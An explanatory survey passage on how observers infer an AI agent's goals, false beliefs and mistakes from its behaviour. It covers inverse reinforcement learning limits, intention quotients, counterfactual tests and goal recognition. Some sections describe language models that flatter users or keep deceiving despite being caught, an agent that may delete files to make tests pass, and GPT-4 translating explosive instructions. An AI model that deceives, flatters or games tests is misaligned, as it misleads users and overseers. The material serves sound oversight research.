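Alanqary and colleagues' full model allows for several kinds of mistake. Its guesses about the agent's goal correlated with people's at 0.87 in a maze and 0.86 with the blocks. People were less good at describing what had gone wrong. When the agent made a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. The samples were small (18 and 27 people).

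### Mistaken models of the world

The robot at the locked door can correct its belief by trying the handle. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, describe agents that stay mistaken despite such evidence, because their model of the world cannot represent the truth. They argue that some misaligned behaviour, including flattery and deception, is rational under such a model.

In their model of flattery, an agent that wants approval can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The agent assumes that the approval rates for the two actions always add up to 100%. Suppose the true rates are 70% for agreement and 90% for correction. Correction is the better choice, but an agent that always agrees sees 70% approval, concludes that correction would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects users sees 90% approval and keeps correcting them, so in both cases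 the agent's own behaviour produces the evidence that seems to justify it.

If users approve of both actions less than half the time, the agent keeps switching, because whichever action it takes makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues prove that the agent is certain to settle on honesty only if users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with a correct model would settle on honesty as long as users approved of correction more often than agreement.

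In their model, whether an agent deceives depends on how likely it thinks it is to get caught. In their example, honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100 and failed deception loses 100, so deception has the higher expected score if the probability of getting caught is below 0.45. An agent that can't assign this a probability above 0.1 will raise its estimate only to 0.1 even if it gets caught every time, so it will still expect deception to earn 80 points on average.

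Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, none newer than 2025, by giving them repeated choices and a record of their last ten results. The language models were mostly honest where the theory predicted honesty, and they switched most often when both approval rates were low. However, an agent that simply repeated what worked and switched after a failure would also switch often when both rates were low.

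In the deception test, the researchers set the models' beliefs through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Models prompted to be overconfident kept deceiving almost every time, even as the chance of getting caught approached 100%, while models prompted to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. This shows that stated beliefs can outweigh experience, but not that a mistaken world model causes models to deceive people in ordinary use, since these models may have just trusted their instructions. An observer who saw only the actions would have seen an agent ignoring repeated failures, but one who could also read the prompt could have attributed this to the beliefs set there.

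Such misalignment is an error in the agent's model of the world rather than in its choice of action, though Xu and colleagues write that it is not an error. This changes the remedy, because heavier penalties won't deter an agent whose model leaves out the possibility of getting caught.

### Which explanation to test first

The observer should start with the explanations that are easiest to confirm or rule out from the log. They should estimate how likely each explanation is before looking closely at the flagged behaviour, because afterwards it is too easy to find an excuse that fits.

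The observer should first check what the agent had seen. If it never came across the crucial fact, a false belief is a strong candidate. If it saw the fact long before it acted, forgetting is more likely. If it saw the fact immediately before, false belief and forgetting are both weak explanations, and the observer should consider slips and limited planning. Testing for limited planning takes more work, because the observer needs a planning program and problems of varying difficulty. The observer should consider a mistaken model of the world last, because it can fit almost any behaviour and usually takes many repetitions to confirm.

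| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent changes course as soon as it sees the fact | It had just seen the fact, or carries on unchanged afterwards |
| Forgetting | Errors become more common as time passes, and the agent goes back to check | Errors are just as common immediately after it saw the fact |
| Slip | The agent makes a single odd move and corrects it at once | It takes several steps in the same wrong direction |
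| Limited planning | Errors occur where the cost appears several moves later | Errors are just as common on problems that need no planning |
| Mistaken world model | The same error survives repeated feedback | The agent gets other cases right that depend on the same assumption |

The agent may also have a different goal, so the observer should include that possibility in every comparison, as with the charger. More than one explanation can be true at once. A robot with a poor memory may also plan badly, and an observer who tests only for forgetting will tend to attribute the planning errors to memory too.

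The coding agent that deleted the folder old_data may have acted on a false belief. If the log shows that it had read a note wrongly calling the folder obsolete, a false belief explains the deletion, and the agent had some reason to hold it. If the agent had just listed the folder's contents and seen files that the project still used, a false belief is a much weaker explanation. If the log doesn't record what the agent read, the observer can't tell whether a false belief or carelessness caused the deletion, and should give a range of probabilities. With the figures from the locked-door example, a prior of between 1% and 10% for a false belief gives a probability of carelessness between 32% and 84%.

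## What actions alone cannot reveal

A complete log of an agent's actions would not be enough to determine its goal. Even if an observer knew what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, that behaviour would be consistent with incompatible accounts of what its goal is and how sensibly the agent pursues it.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function, which assigns a reward to each state or action, from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) found that even in the easiest case, where the agent behaves optimally, many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

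Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction every morning and always turns left to the kitchen, never right to the workshop. If each room can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the robot's choice is optimal whenever the kitchen is worth at least as much as the workshop, which is true of half of all possible pairs of values. Watching the robot make the same choice for another year would not rule out any more pairs. Ten unconnected junctions of this kind would reduce the possibilities to 1 in 1,024 of the original range, but that still leaves infinitely many. These always include a reward of zero for everything, which fits any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

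Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes none of the agent's preferences. But the robot may go to the kitchen because parcels belong there or because the kitchen has a charger, and these goals will lead to different behaviour if somebody moves the charger.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. At the junction, that means a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the workshop. This method selects a reward function without adding evidence for it, because a robot that only slightly prefers the kitchen would behave the same way.

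An agent that sometimes errs reveals more about its preferences than one that never does. Suppose the robot turns left 73% of the time, and the observer assumes that it chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), where β represents how careful the robot is. Then β times the difference in reward must be about 1. The difference is about 1 if β is 1, and 0.1 if β is 10, so the observer can measure the strength of the preference only if they already know β. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which reward functions fit the policy of an agent that randomises in a similar way. Seeing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, helps narrow them down.

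### One policy, incompatible goals

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

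"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

Suppose a coding agent is clearing a full disk and can either archive or delete each old file. It always archives. At least three agents would do this:

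| Agent | Reward for archiving | Reward for deleting | How it chooses | Loss per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward | 0 |
| Self-defeating | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward | 1 |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Archives, whatever the rewards | 0 |

The last column shows the rational value loss, which is how far each agent's action falls short of the best one available for its goal. The rational agent's loss is always zero. The agent with no goal also loses nothing, because every action is equally good to it. The self-defeating agent has the opposite goal to the rational agent and always chooses the worst action for that goal, so its loss is as large as possible. The same log therefore fits both an agent that never makes a mistake and one whose every action is a mistake.

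Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and their three kinds of agent act the same way in every situation it covers, so more observation doesn't help tell them apart.

The ambiguity matters if somebody acts on the inferred goal. Suppose a second program must finish clearing the disk according to the first agent's goal, and each action could be worth anything from −1 to 1 point. The program could lose up to 2 points per file if it archives everything, but at most 1 point per file on average if it tosses a coin for each one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss when nothing is known about the goal.

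### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The self-defeating agent seems contrived, so it is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the coding agent's whole policy has 1,000 lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the policy. All three agents in the table come close to this minimum:

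- The agent with no goal needs the 1,000 lines and one more to set every reward to zero.
- The rational agent needs a short instruction to take the action with the highest reward, and a reward function that runs the 1,000 lines and gives 1 point to whichever action they select.
- The self-defeating agent needs the same program as the rational one, with two minus signs.

The observer wants a pair that describes the agent's real goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such a pair to be considerably longer, since it has to specify the size of every bias, and people disagree even about what counts as one. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in the argument, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy. If the agent really works by applying a planner to a goal, a program that copies this process may be as short as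 any other.

Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function gives the same behaviour, with a program of almost the same length. The extra minus signs don't necessarily count against the reversed version, because many planning programs minimise cost, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. "Take the action with the lowest number" describes both an agent that keeps its costs down and an agent that always does what it likes least. The two programs can be identical, so an observer can't use program length to tell the agents apart.

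Reading the agent's program may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but her program would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stands for that probability.

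### What modest assumptions restore

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, and that an algorithm needs such assumptions too.

In the full-disk example, two assumptions would be enough for the observer to conclude that the agent prefers archiving, though not by how much. The first is that the agent has a preference between the actions, which rules out the agent with no goal. The second is that it chooses what it prefers more than half the time, which rules out the self-defeating agent.

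These assumptions are modest, but they can fail. Suppose the agent prefers deleting by 1 point, but archives eight out of ten files because "archive" comes first in its menu. An observer who assumes ordinary random error, with β = 1, expects the agent to choose its preferred action 73% of the time. If the observer starts with even odds that the agent prefers archiving, those odds rise to about 400 to 1 after ten files. If the habit continues, more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The observer could expose the habit by reversing the menu, but not by watching alone.

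Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the conditions under which the standard models of behaviour are robust to error. They also summarise earlier tests. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the agent's biases can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

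Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. The risk is greater when the log is incomplete. If the archiving tool was down one afternoon and the log doesn't show it, the observer will mistake a forced deletion for a preference for deleting.

Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward function does little harm if someone only wants to imitate the agent and the function helps them do so. But an observer who wants to know whether the agent is irrational needs the correct one. The developer's request helps because it is evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the agent's actions, though it shows only which goal the agent was given.

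### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

An observer may care less about what an agent wants than about what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* asks how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another, on assumptions that are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts on a causal model of the world.
- In the original environment, this model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision.
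- The agent takes whichever decision its model rates highest on average.
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and has seen the results of every decision.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its developers want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level *z*. Some patients in the original data had this blood pressure naturally. The smallest advantage that the AI could believe treatment 1 has over treatment 0 for the new patients is

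P₁(*z* and success) + P₀(*z* and failure) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of all the original patients under each treatment. If this number is above zero, the AI must prefer treatment 1, and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

In the example, 40% of the original patients had blood pressure *z*. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The AI may therefore believe that, for the new patients, treatment 1's success rate is up to 80 percentage points higher than treatment 0's, or up to 40 points lower. The observer can't rule out either choice, even though treatment 1 never failed at this blood pressure.

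The uncertainty comes from the other 60% of patients. Nobody has seen how they would respond to treatment at blood pressure *z*, and they may differ from the patients who had it naturally, for instance in fitness. One AI may believe that treatment 1 would fail on all of them and treatment 0 would work, while another may believe nearly the opposite. Both beliefs can be consistent with all the original data. With the same success rates, the bound becomes positive only if more than two-thirds of the original patients had blood pressure *z*.

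Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's model can be wrong about the original environment by up to 10 percentage points, the bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of the cases that the observer counts as successes, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If its idea of health may be unrelated to the observer's, both bounds are −1, and the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the record. The same is true if the AI learns that patients' blood pressure will change but not how.

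Behaviour also can't show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The paper also gives limits on how much harm the AI believes it does, but the printed formula must be wrong, because it gives the maximum harm when both treatments always work, and in that case neither does any harm. Under the paper's definition, treatment 1 harms a patient if it fails where treatment 0 would have worked. Treatment 1 worked for 60% of the original patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of them.

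All these limits are worst cases, because they allow for every causal model that fits the data, however strange. An observer with good reason to think some of these models are unlikely can predict more.

### An experiment with assigned values

The proofs show that limits exist, but not how much they matter in practice. Starace and Soule (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, using agents whose values they had assigned. They prompted Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play characters exploring a dungeon of 100 rooms described in text. Each character had one of 36 profiles, which combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which pair good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

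The rooms contained moral dilemmas, such as an officer offering power in return for help with a corrupt scheme, and objects that tested motivation, such as a valuable but heavy idol. After filtering, the data covered 10,338 games and 1.2 million steps. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on 70% of the games and tested them on a separate 15%.

The networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time. The best network identified the belief system 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The predictions captured 97% of the information about motivations and 16% of the information about belief systems. The table shows how often the best network correctly identified each belief system.

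| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| Neutral | 25.6 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Chaotic | 30.0 | 28.1 | 59.4 |

The network predicted "true neutral", the middle cell, too often. This label was correct for 11% of the test data, but the network chose it 16% of the time, and only 23% of those predictions were correct. It labelled about a fifth of the chaotic neutral and lawful neutral characters true neutral, and nearly as many of the neutral good and chaotic good. Starace and Soule explain that many values lead to the same helpful act. A character may free a captive out of compassion, because the law requires it, or to keep a balance between two sides. Betrayal and exploitation have fewer explanations, which would account for the better results on two of the three evil types.

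Giving characters more opportunities to show their moral values helped only a little. Increasing the share of rooms that tested those values from 30% to 81%, and adding the questions characters asked about their surroundings, raised an older type of network's score from 19.2% to 23.0%.

The contrast between motivations and beliefs is real in these data, but part of it comes from the choice of categories. A character that minimises its number of moves is motivated by speed almost by definition, whereas neighbouring belief systems overlap by design. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system rated this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the evil profile. Starace and Soule say that such protective choices are widespread in the data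 and probably result from Llama's safety training. No observer could infer evil values from that action, possibly because the model wasn't acting on them.

The networks also did much worse on characters played by other models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without retraining.

| Model playing the characters | Belief system | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 59 |
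| Mistral-7B | 21.5 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4 | 64 |
| Chance | 11.1 | 25 |

Starace and Soule describe the belief results for the other three models as being at chance level. That is true of Llama 3.3-70B, where the network gave the same answer for 99% of games, but Mistral's figure is nearly double the chance rate over about 1,000 games. Llama 3.3-70B played its characters as coherently as Llama 3.1-8B did, according to a judge that wasn't told which model it was rating, but its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the smaller model. The networks had evidently learned Llama 3.1-8B's phrasing along with its characters' choices. Networks trained on each model separately might do better, but nobody has tested this.

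Role-played values are also a limited substitute for an agent's own. The model played a role assigned in a prompt, and nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to hide that role. Values acquired in training might be easier or harder to infer from an agent's actions, and would presumably be harder to infer if the agent were trying to conceal them.

### Whether there is a goal to find

All of this assumes that the agent has a goal, even if the observer can't identify it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. Under that measure, the better we can predict a mouse's moves through a maze by assuming it is trying to get the cheese, the more strongly the mouse is directed at the cheese.

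Some objections concern goals that the agent can't affect. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese optimally. This is a fair criticism of a measure that compares the mouse's moves only with what is actually in the maze. But a mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese will probably search systematically, and an observer who models its beliefs can distinguish this from wandering.

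The more serious objection is that actions don't show how specific an agent's goal is. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player's record of quick wins fits both the goal of winning and the goal of winning within an hour. An observer can always add another condition that the behaviour happens to meet.

Actions are even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To work out which, the first has to reason about what the second expects it to think, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

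An observer can still use rationality scores even though the verdict depends on stated assumptions. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the action costs and the model of the environment will calculate the same score. If they disagree about the goals, they can test whose list better predicts what the agent does next, so the verdict isn't just a matter of taste.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also accept that behaviour is limited as evidence, and they examine the model's internals as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of different sizes to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of an agent responding to the task. The researchers then trained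 probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with this map. An observer can use such a map to compare a wrong turn with the agent's apparent estimate of its position.

In some grids in the same experiments, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. A detour to the key is a mistake unless the agent also wants keys. Probes might help to determine whether it does, but someone would first have to think of that possibility and train a probe for it.

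## Gathering more evidence through counterfactual tests and better observation

Watching an agent do the same thing for longer may provide no new evidence, because many combinations of goals and planning fit the same behaviour. An observer with access to the agent can test it in situations it did not face while being observed. An observer who lacks access can still arrange to see more of its future actions.

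### Measuring how far the agent worked towards an outcome

Suppose the delivery robot has knocked over a vase, and its log doesn't show whether it was aiming for the vase, careless or unlucky. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson et al., 2023) proposes comparing the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy with the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy. The method models the environment as a Markov decision process and uses a program called a model checker to calculate these three probabilities for each state in the trace.

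The scope of agency is the highest probability minus the lowest, so it measures how much the agent's choices could still have mattered. The intention quotient locates the agent within that range:

quotient = (agent's probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability).

The quotient is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring about the outcome, and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent it.

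Suppose the observer examines two moments before the vase fell. In the first, the robot was approaching the vase on a dry floor. In the second, it was sliding on a wet floor.

| Moment | Highest | Lowest | Robot's own | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Sliding | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |

While sliding, the robot did all it could to avoid the vase, but by then this made almost no difference. The quotient for the whole trace is therefore an average weighted by scope:

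(0.70 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0) / (0.70 + 0.05) = 0.8.

An unweighted average would be 0.43, which gives the robot far too much credit for braking too late.

The observer then chooses an upper and a lower threshold for the quotient and a minimum for the average scope. There are three possible verdicts:

- Intentional: the average scope reaches the minimum, and the quotient is at or above the upper threshold.
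- Not intentional: the average scope reaches the minimum, and the quotient is at or below the lower threshold.
- Not enough evidence: the average scope is too small, or the quotient lies between the thresholds.

In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.75 and 0.25 and the minimum scope at 0.5. The robot's quotient of 0.8 is high enough for a verdict of "intentional", but its average scope of 0.375 is below the minimum, so there is not enough evidence for that verdict.

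An upper threshold below 1 allows for agents that pursue an outcome imperfectly. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives three possible reasons for this: their training stopped too early, they were balancing several goals, or they trained in an environment slightly different from the real one.

The result also depends on which policies count as alternatives. If they include a policy of never moving the car, which would hit nobody, ordinary driving will look like a choice to take risks. The case study excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

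Missing states can make the quotient much less certain, depending on their scope. If the log omits a third moment with a scope of 0.7, and the observer can't tell what the robot's policy would have done there, the trace's quotient could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.90. If the missing moment had a scope of 0.05, the quotient would be between 0.75 and 0.81.

The same calculation can show that an agent is pursuing its assigned goal poorly. If the outcome is the one the user asked for, a large scope and a low quotient mean that the agent could have made success much more likely but didn't. Cano Córdoba also proves that the quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so calculating one gives the other.

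### Testing nearby scenarios

When the evidence is insufficient, the method generates scenarios close to the real one and adds them to the average. An expert can propose these scenarios, for example by asking what would have happened if the road had been dry. A program can also generate them by keeping the main sequence of events and varying the surroundings within set ranges. The third option is to use a mathematical distance between states, which needs the least expert knowledge but takes a lot of computation and is hard to explain.

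In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The model has about 120,000 states, and the car can brake, accelerate or coast. On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, because braking on that road would have changed little.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the position and slipperiness of the wet patch, how cautiously the pedestrian crossed, and whether the truck was there. They added five scenarios at a time.

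| Scenarios, including the original | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both figures passed their thresholds and the verdict was "intentional". The calculation took a little over five minutes.

This was the right answer, because according to the thesis, the car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The study also tested a reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian and a cautious one. All three were almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace, but a single scenario with a large scope separated them clearly. The cautious driver's quotient settled at 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which gave a verdict of "not intentional". The reckless driver's stayed at about 0.53, and the method reached its limit of 100 scenarios without a verdict. That seems reasonable,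 since a reckless driver neither seeks nor tries to avoid a collision.

These are handmade drivers in one small simulation, and nobody has checked whether the verdicts match people's judgements. The procedure also keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a verdict, so random variation could push a borderline agent past a threshold. An observer can prevent this by fixing the number of scenarios in advance.

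A larger obstacle is that the method needs the agent's policy, not only its trace, because the quotient depends on what the agent would do from every state, including states in scenarios that never happened. An observer could estimate the policy from many earlier traces, but errors in the estimate would carry over into the verdict. With a single trace and a good model of the environment, the observer can still calculate the scope, which shows which steps were worth examining and which made no difference.

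The method also ignores the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 as 80 on speed signs and so accelerates in slow zones. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the verdict is still useful, since other road users face the same danger either way. But the verdict would mislead an engineer, who needs to know that the car misreads the signs.

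### Fixing the outcome in advance

The intention quotient can't separate what an agent wants from the side effects of getting it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Starting the fire made the loss of the car as likely as possible, so Bob's quotient for destroying the car is 1, even if he would have been glad to see it survive.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which is the source of the example, proposes a different test. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless. He didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

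This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and preferences, which an observer can't see. In the simpler behavioural version, the observer fixes the outcome in advance, reruns the agent, and checks whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the agent intended the outcome.

Ward and colleagues apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In one earlier experiment, the coin was always at the far end during training. When researchers later placed it in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did not run to the end in this test. The two agents would have looked the same in any level with the coin at the end.

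The test also works for steps towards a goal. In another example, the language model GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana" and was told in its prompt that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then hinted at bananas, so getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended step.

The developer with the missing folder could also use a counterfactual test. The agent may have deleted old_data to make the tests pass or to free disk space. The developer reruns the agent in two copies of the project, one where the tests already pass and one with plenty of free disk space. If the agent leaves the folder alone only in the first copy, it was deleting the folder to make the tests pass.

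An agent sometimes needs several reasons to act. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The formal definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. Checking every possible set is usually impractical. If a test guarantees a single outcome and the agent carries on as before, this shows only that the outcome wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

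Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and preferences if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible intervention and keeps its original policy only while that policy is strictly better than the alternative. These conditions are hard to assume when an observer suspects irrational behaviour. An agent that deletes old_data out of habit will do so even if the tests already pass, and the behavioural test will then miss the reason the agent formed the habit.

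The test can also find intentions that aren't there. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, in which case the result is wrong. Or it may have understood all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case they think the help may have been intentional. Either way, the sentence did more than set the outcome. The developer should therefore repair the tests in the copied project instead of telling the agent that they pass, because a message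 could change its behaviour for other reasons. Language models also vary from run to run, so one changed answer is weak evidence unless the agent behaves consistently when nothing has changed.

### Recovering the agent's model of the world

Intervening can also reveal what an agent has learned about its environment. An earlier theorem showed that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent can use its choices to work out the probabilities that govern its environment. That theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

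The method asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the delivery robot expects the lift to answer. The robot must call the lift 20 times and can succeed in either of two ways:

- It flashes a green light first, and the lift then answers at most *k* times.
- It flashes a red light first, and the lift then answers more than *k* times.

The colour shows which result the robot's policy favours. The lift actually answers nine times in ten, so a robot that always picks the better bet will flash red for every *k* up to 17 and green from 18 onwards. Dividing the last *k* before the switch by the number of calls gives an estimate of 17/20, or 0.85.

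More calls make the estimate more precise. If the agent always picks the better bet, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.15 with 20 calls and about 0.013 with 1,000. The agent can be imperfect, as long as its chance of success on every goal of this kind is more than half the best possible.

The result holds even if the robot can't see whether the lift has answered. The goals depend on what actually happens, so the robot can achieve them without knowing it. There is no time limit, so the robot can act at random after the first step and still make its 20 calls eventually. It needs knowledge only to choose the colour of the light.

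Cifuentes points out that the result depends on these features. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could do well without knowing about the hidden parts of its world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

The observer learns how the agent thinks actions change the world, but not what the agent wants or where it thinks it is. The theorem also gives limited help in finding false beliefs, because it applies to agents that do well at a huge range of goals, and they can do that only if their choices reflect the true probabilities. A robot that wrongly thinks the lift is usually broken fails this condition. The observer could still offer it the same bets, and an early switch from red to green would suggest that it expects few answers, but the theorem no longer guarantees that interpretation.

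### Choosing when and where to look

An observer who can't experiment on the agent may still be able to choose what to watch. In active goal recognition, the observer plans its observations, usually because observing takes time or other resources.

*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) simulates an agent that walks along a corridor of 21 positions to a door that only the observer can open. At each step, the observer can gain 10 points by doing other work or lose 2 points to see where the agent is. The observer gains 100 points for opening the right door when the agent is there and loses 100 for a mistake. The table shows the average score over 1,000 runs, with later points counting for slightly less.

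| What the observer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sees the agent at every step for free | 223.1 |
| Balances work and looking | 205.3 |
| Only works | 157.1 |
| Does no other work | 68.1 |

In the best plan, the observer worked for several steps before looking once, because it could learn little from an early look about which door the agent wanted. If the agent was waiting at a door, the observer opened it. Otherwise, the observer went back to work before looking again. With this plan, a few well-timed looks were nearly as useful as constant free observation.

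Planning takes a lot of computation because the observer has to consider every combination of its own situation, the agent's position and the agent's goal. The planning program failed on versions with more than about 6,000 states. The simulated agent also walked straight to its door and waited. The observer would have to look more often at an agent that wandered, and allow for the wandering in its plan.

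If the observer can watch only one place, the best choice is one where both seeing the agent and not seeing it change the probability of each goal. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* illustrates this with a single monitor on a map with two possible destinations. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to be going to room A or room B, and takes the lift on 90% of trips to A and 20% of trips to B. A sensor at the lift raises the probability of A to 82% if it detects the robot and lowers it to 11% if it doesn't. A sensor at the entrance, which the robot passes on every trip, would leave both probabilities at 50%.

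A developer with limited storage for logs could apply the same idea. Recording every file a coding agent opens at the start of a task may reveal little if all its tasks begin with the same files. The developer would do better to record full details just before a deletion or a change of permissions, where the possible goals lead to different actions.

### Redesigning the environment

Sometimes no observation can distinguish two goals early on, because the agent would do the same things for both. Goal recognition design changes the environment so that the paths to different goals separate sooner.

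The standard measure is worst-case distinctiveness, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014. For two goals, it is the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for both can share. Suppose a coding agent lists the files, reads the settings and runs the tests, whether its goal is to fix a bug or prepare a release. The worst-case distinctiveness is 3, so an observer may have to wait for the fourth action to tell the goals apart. If the agent had to begin each kind of task in a different folder, the measure would fall to 0.

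Small changes can be enough. In an example in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), removing one available action reduces the measure to 0. However, if that action was part of the quickest plan for some goal, the agent will now take longer to reach that goal. The paper also shows that the same techniques can rearrange an environment to keep goals private for as long as possible.

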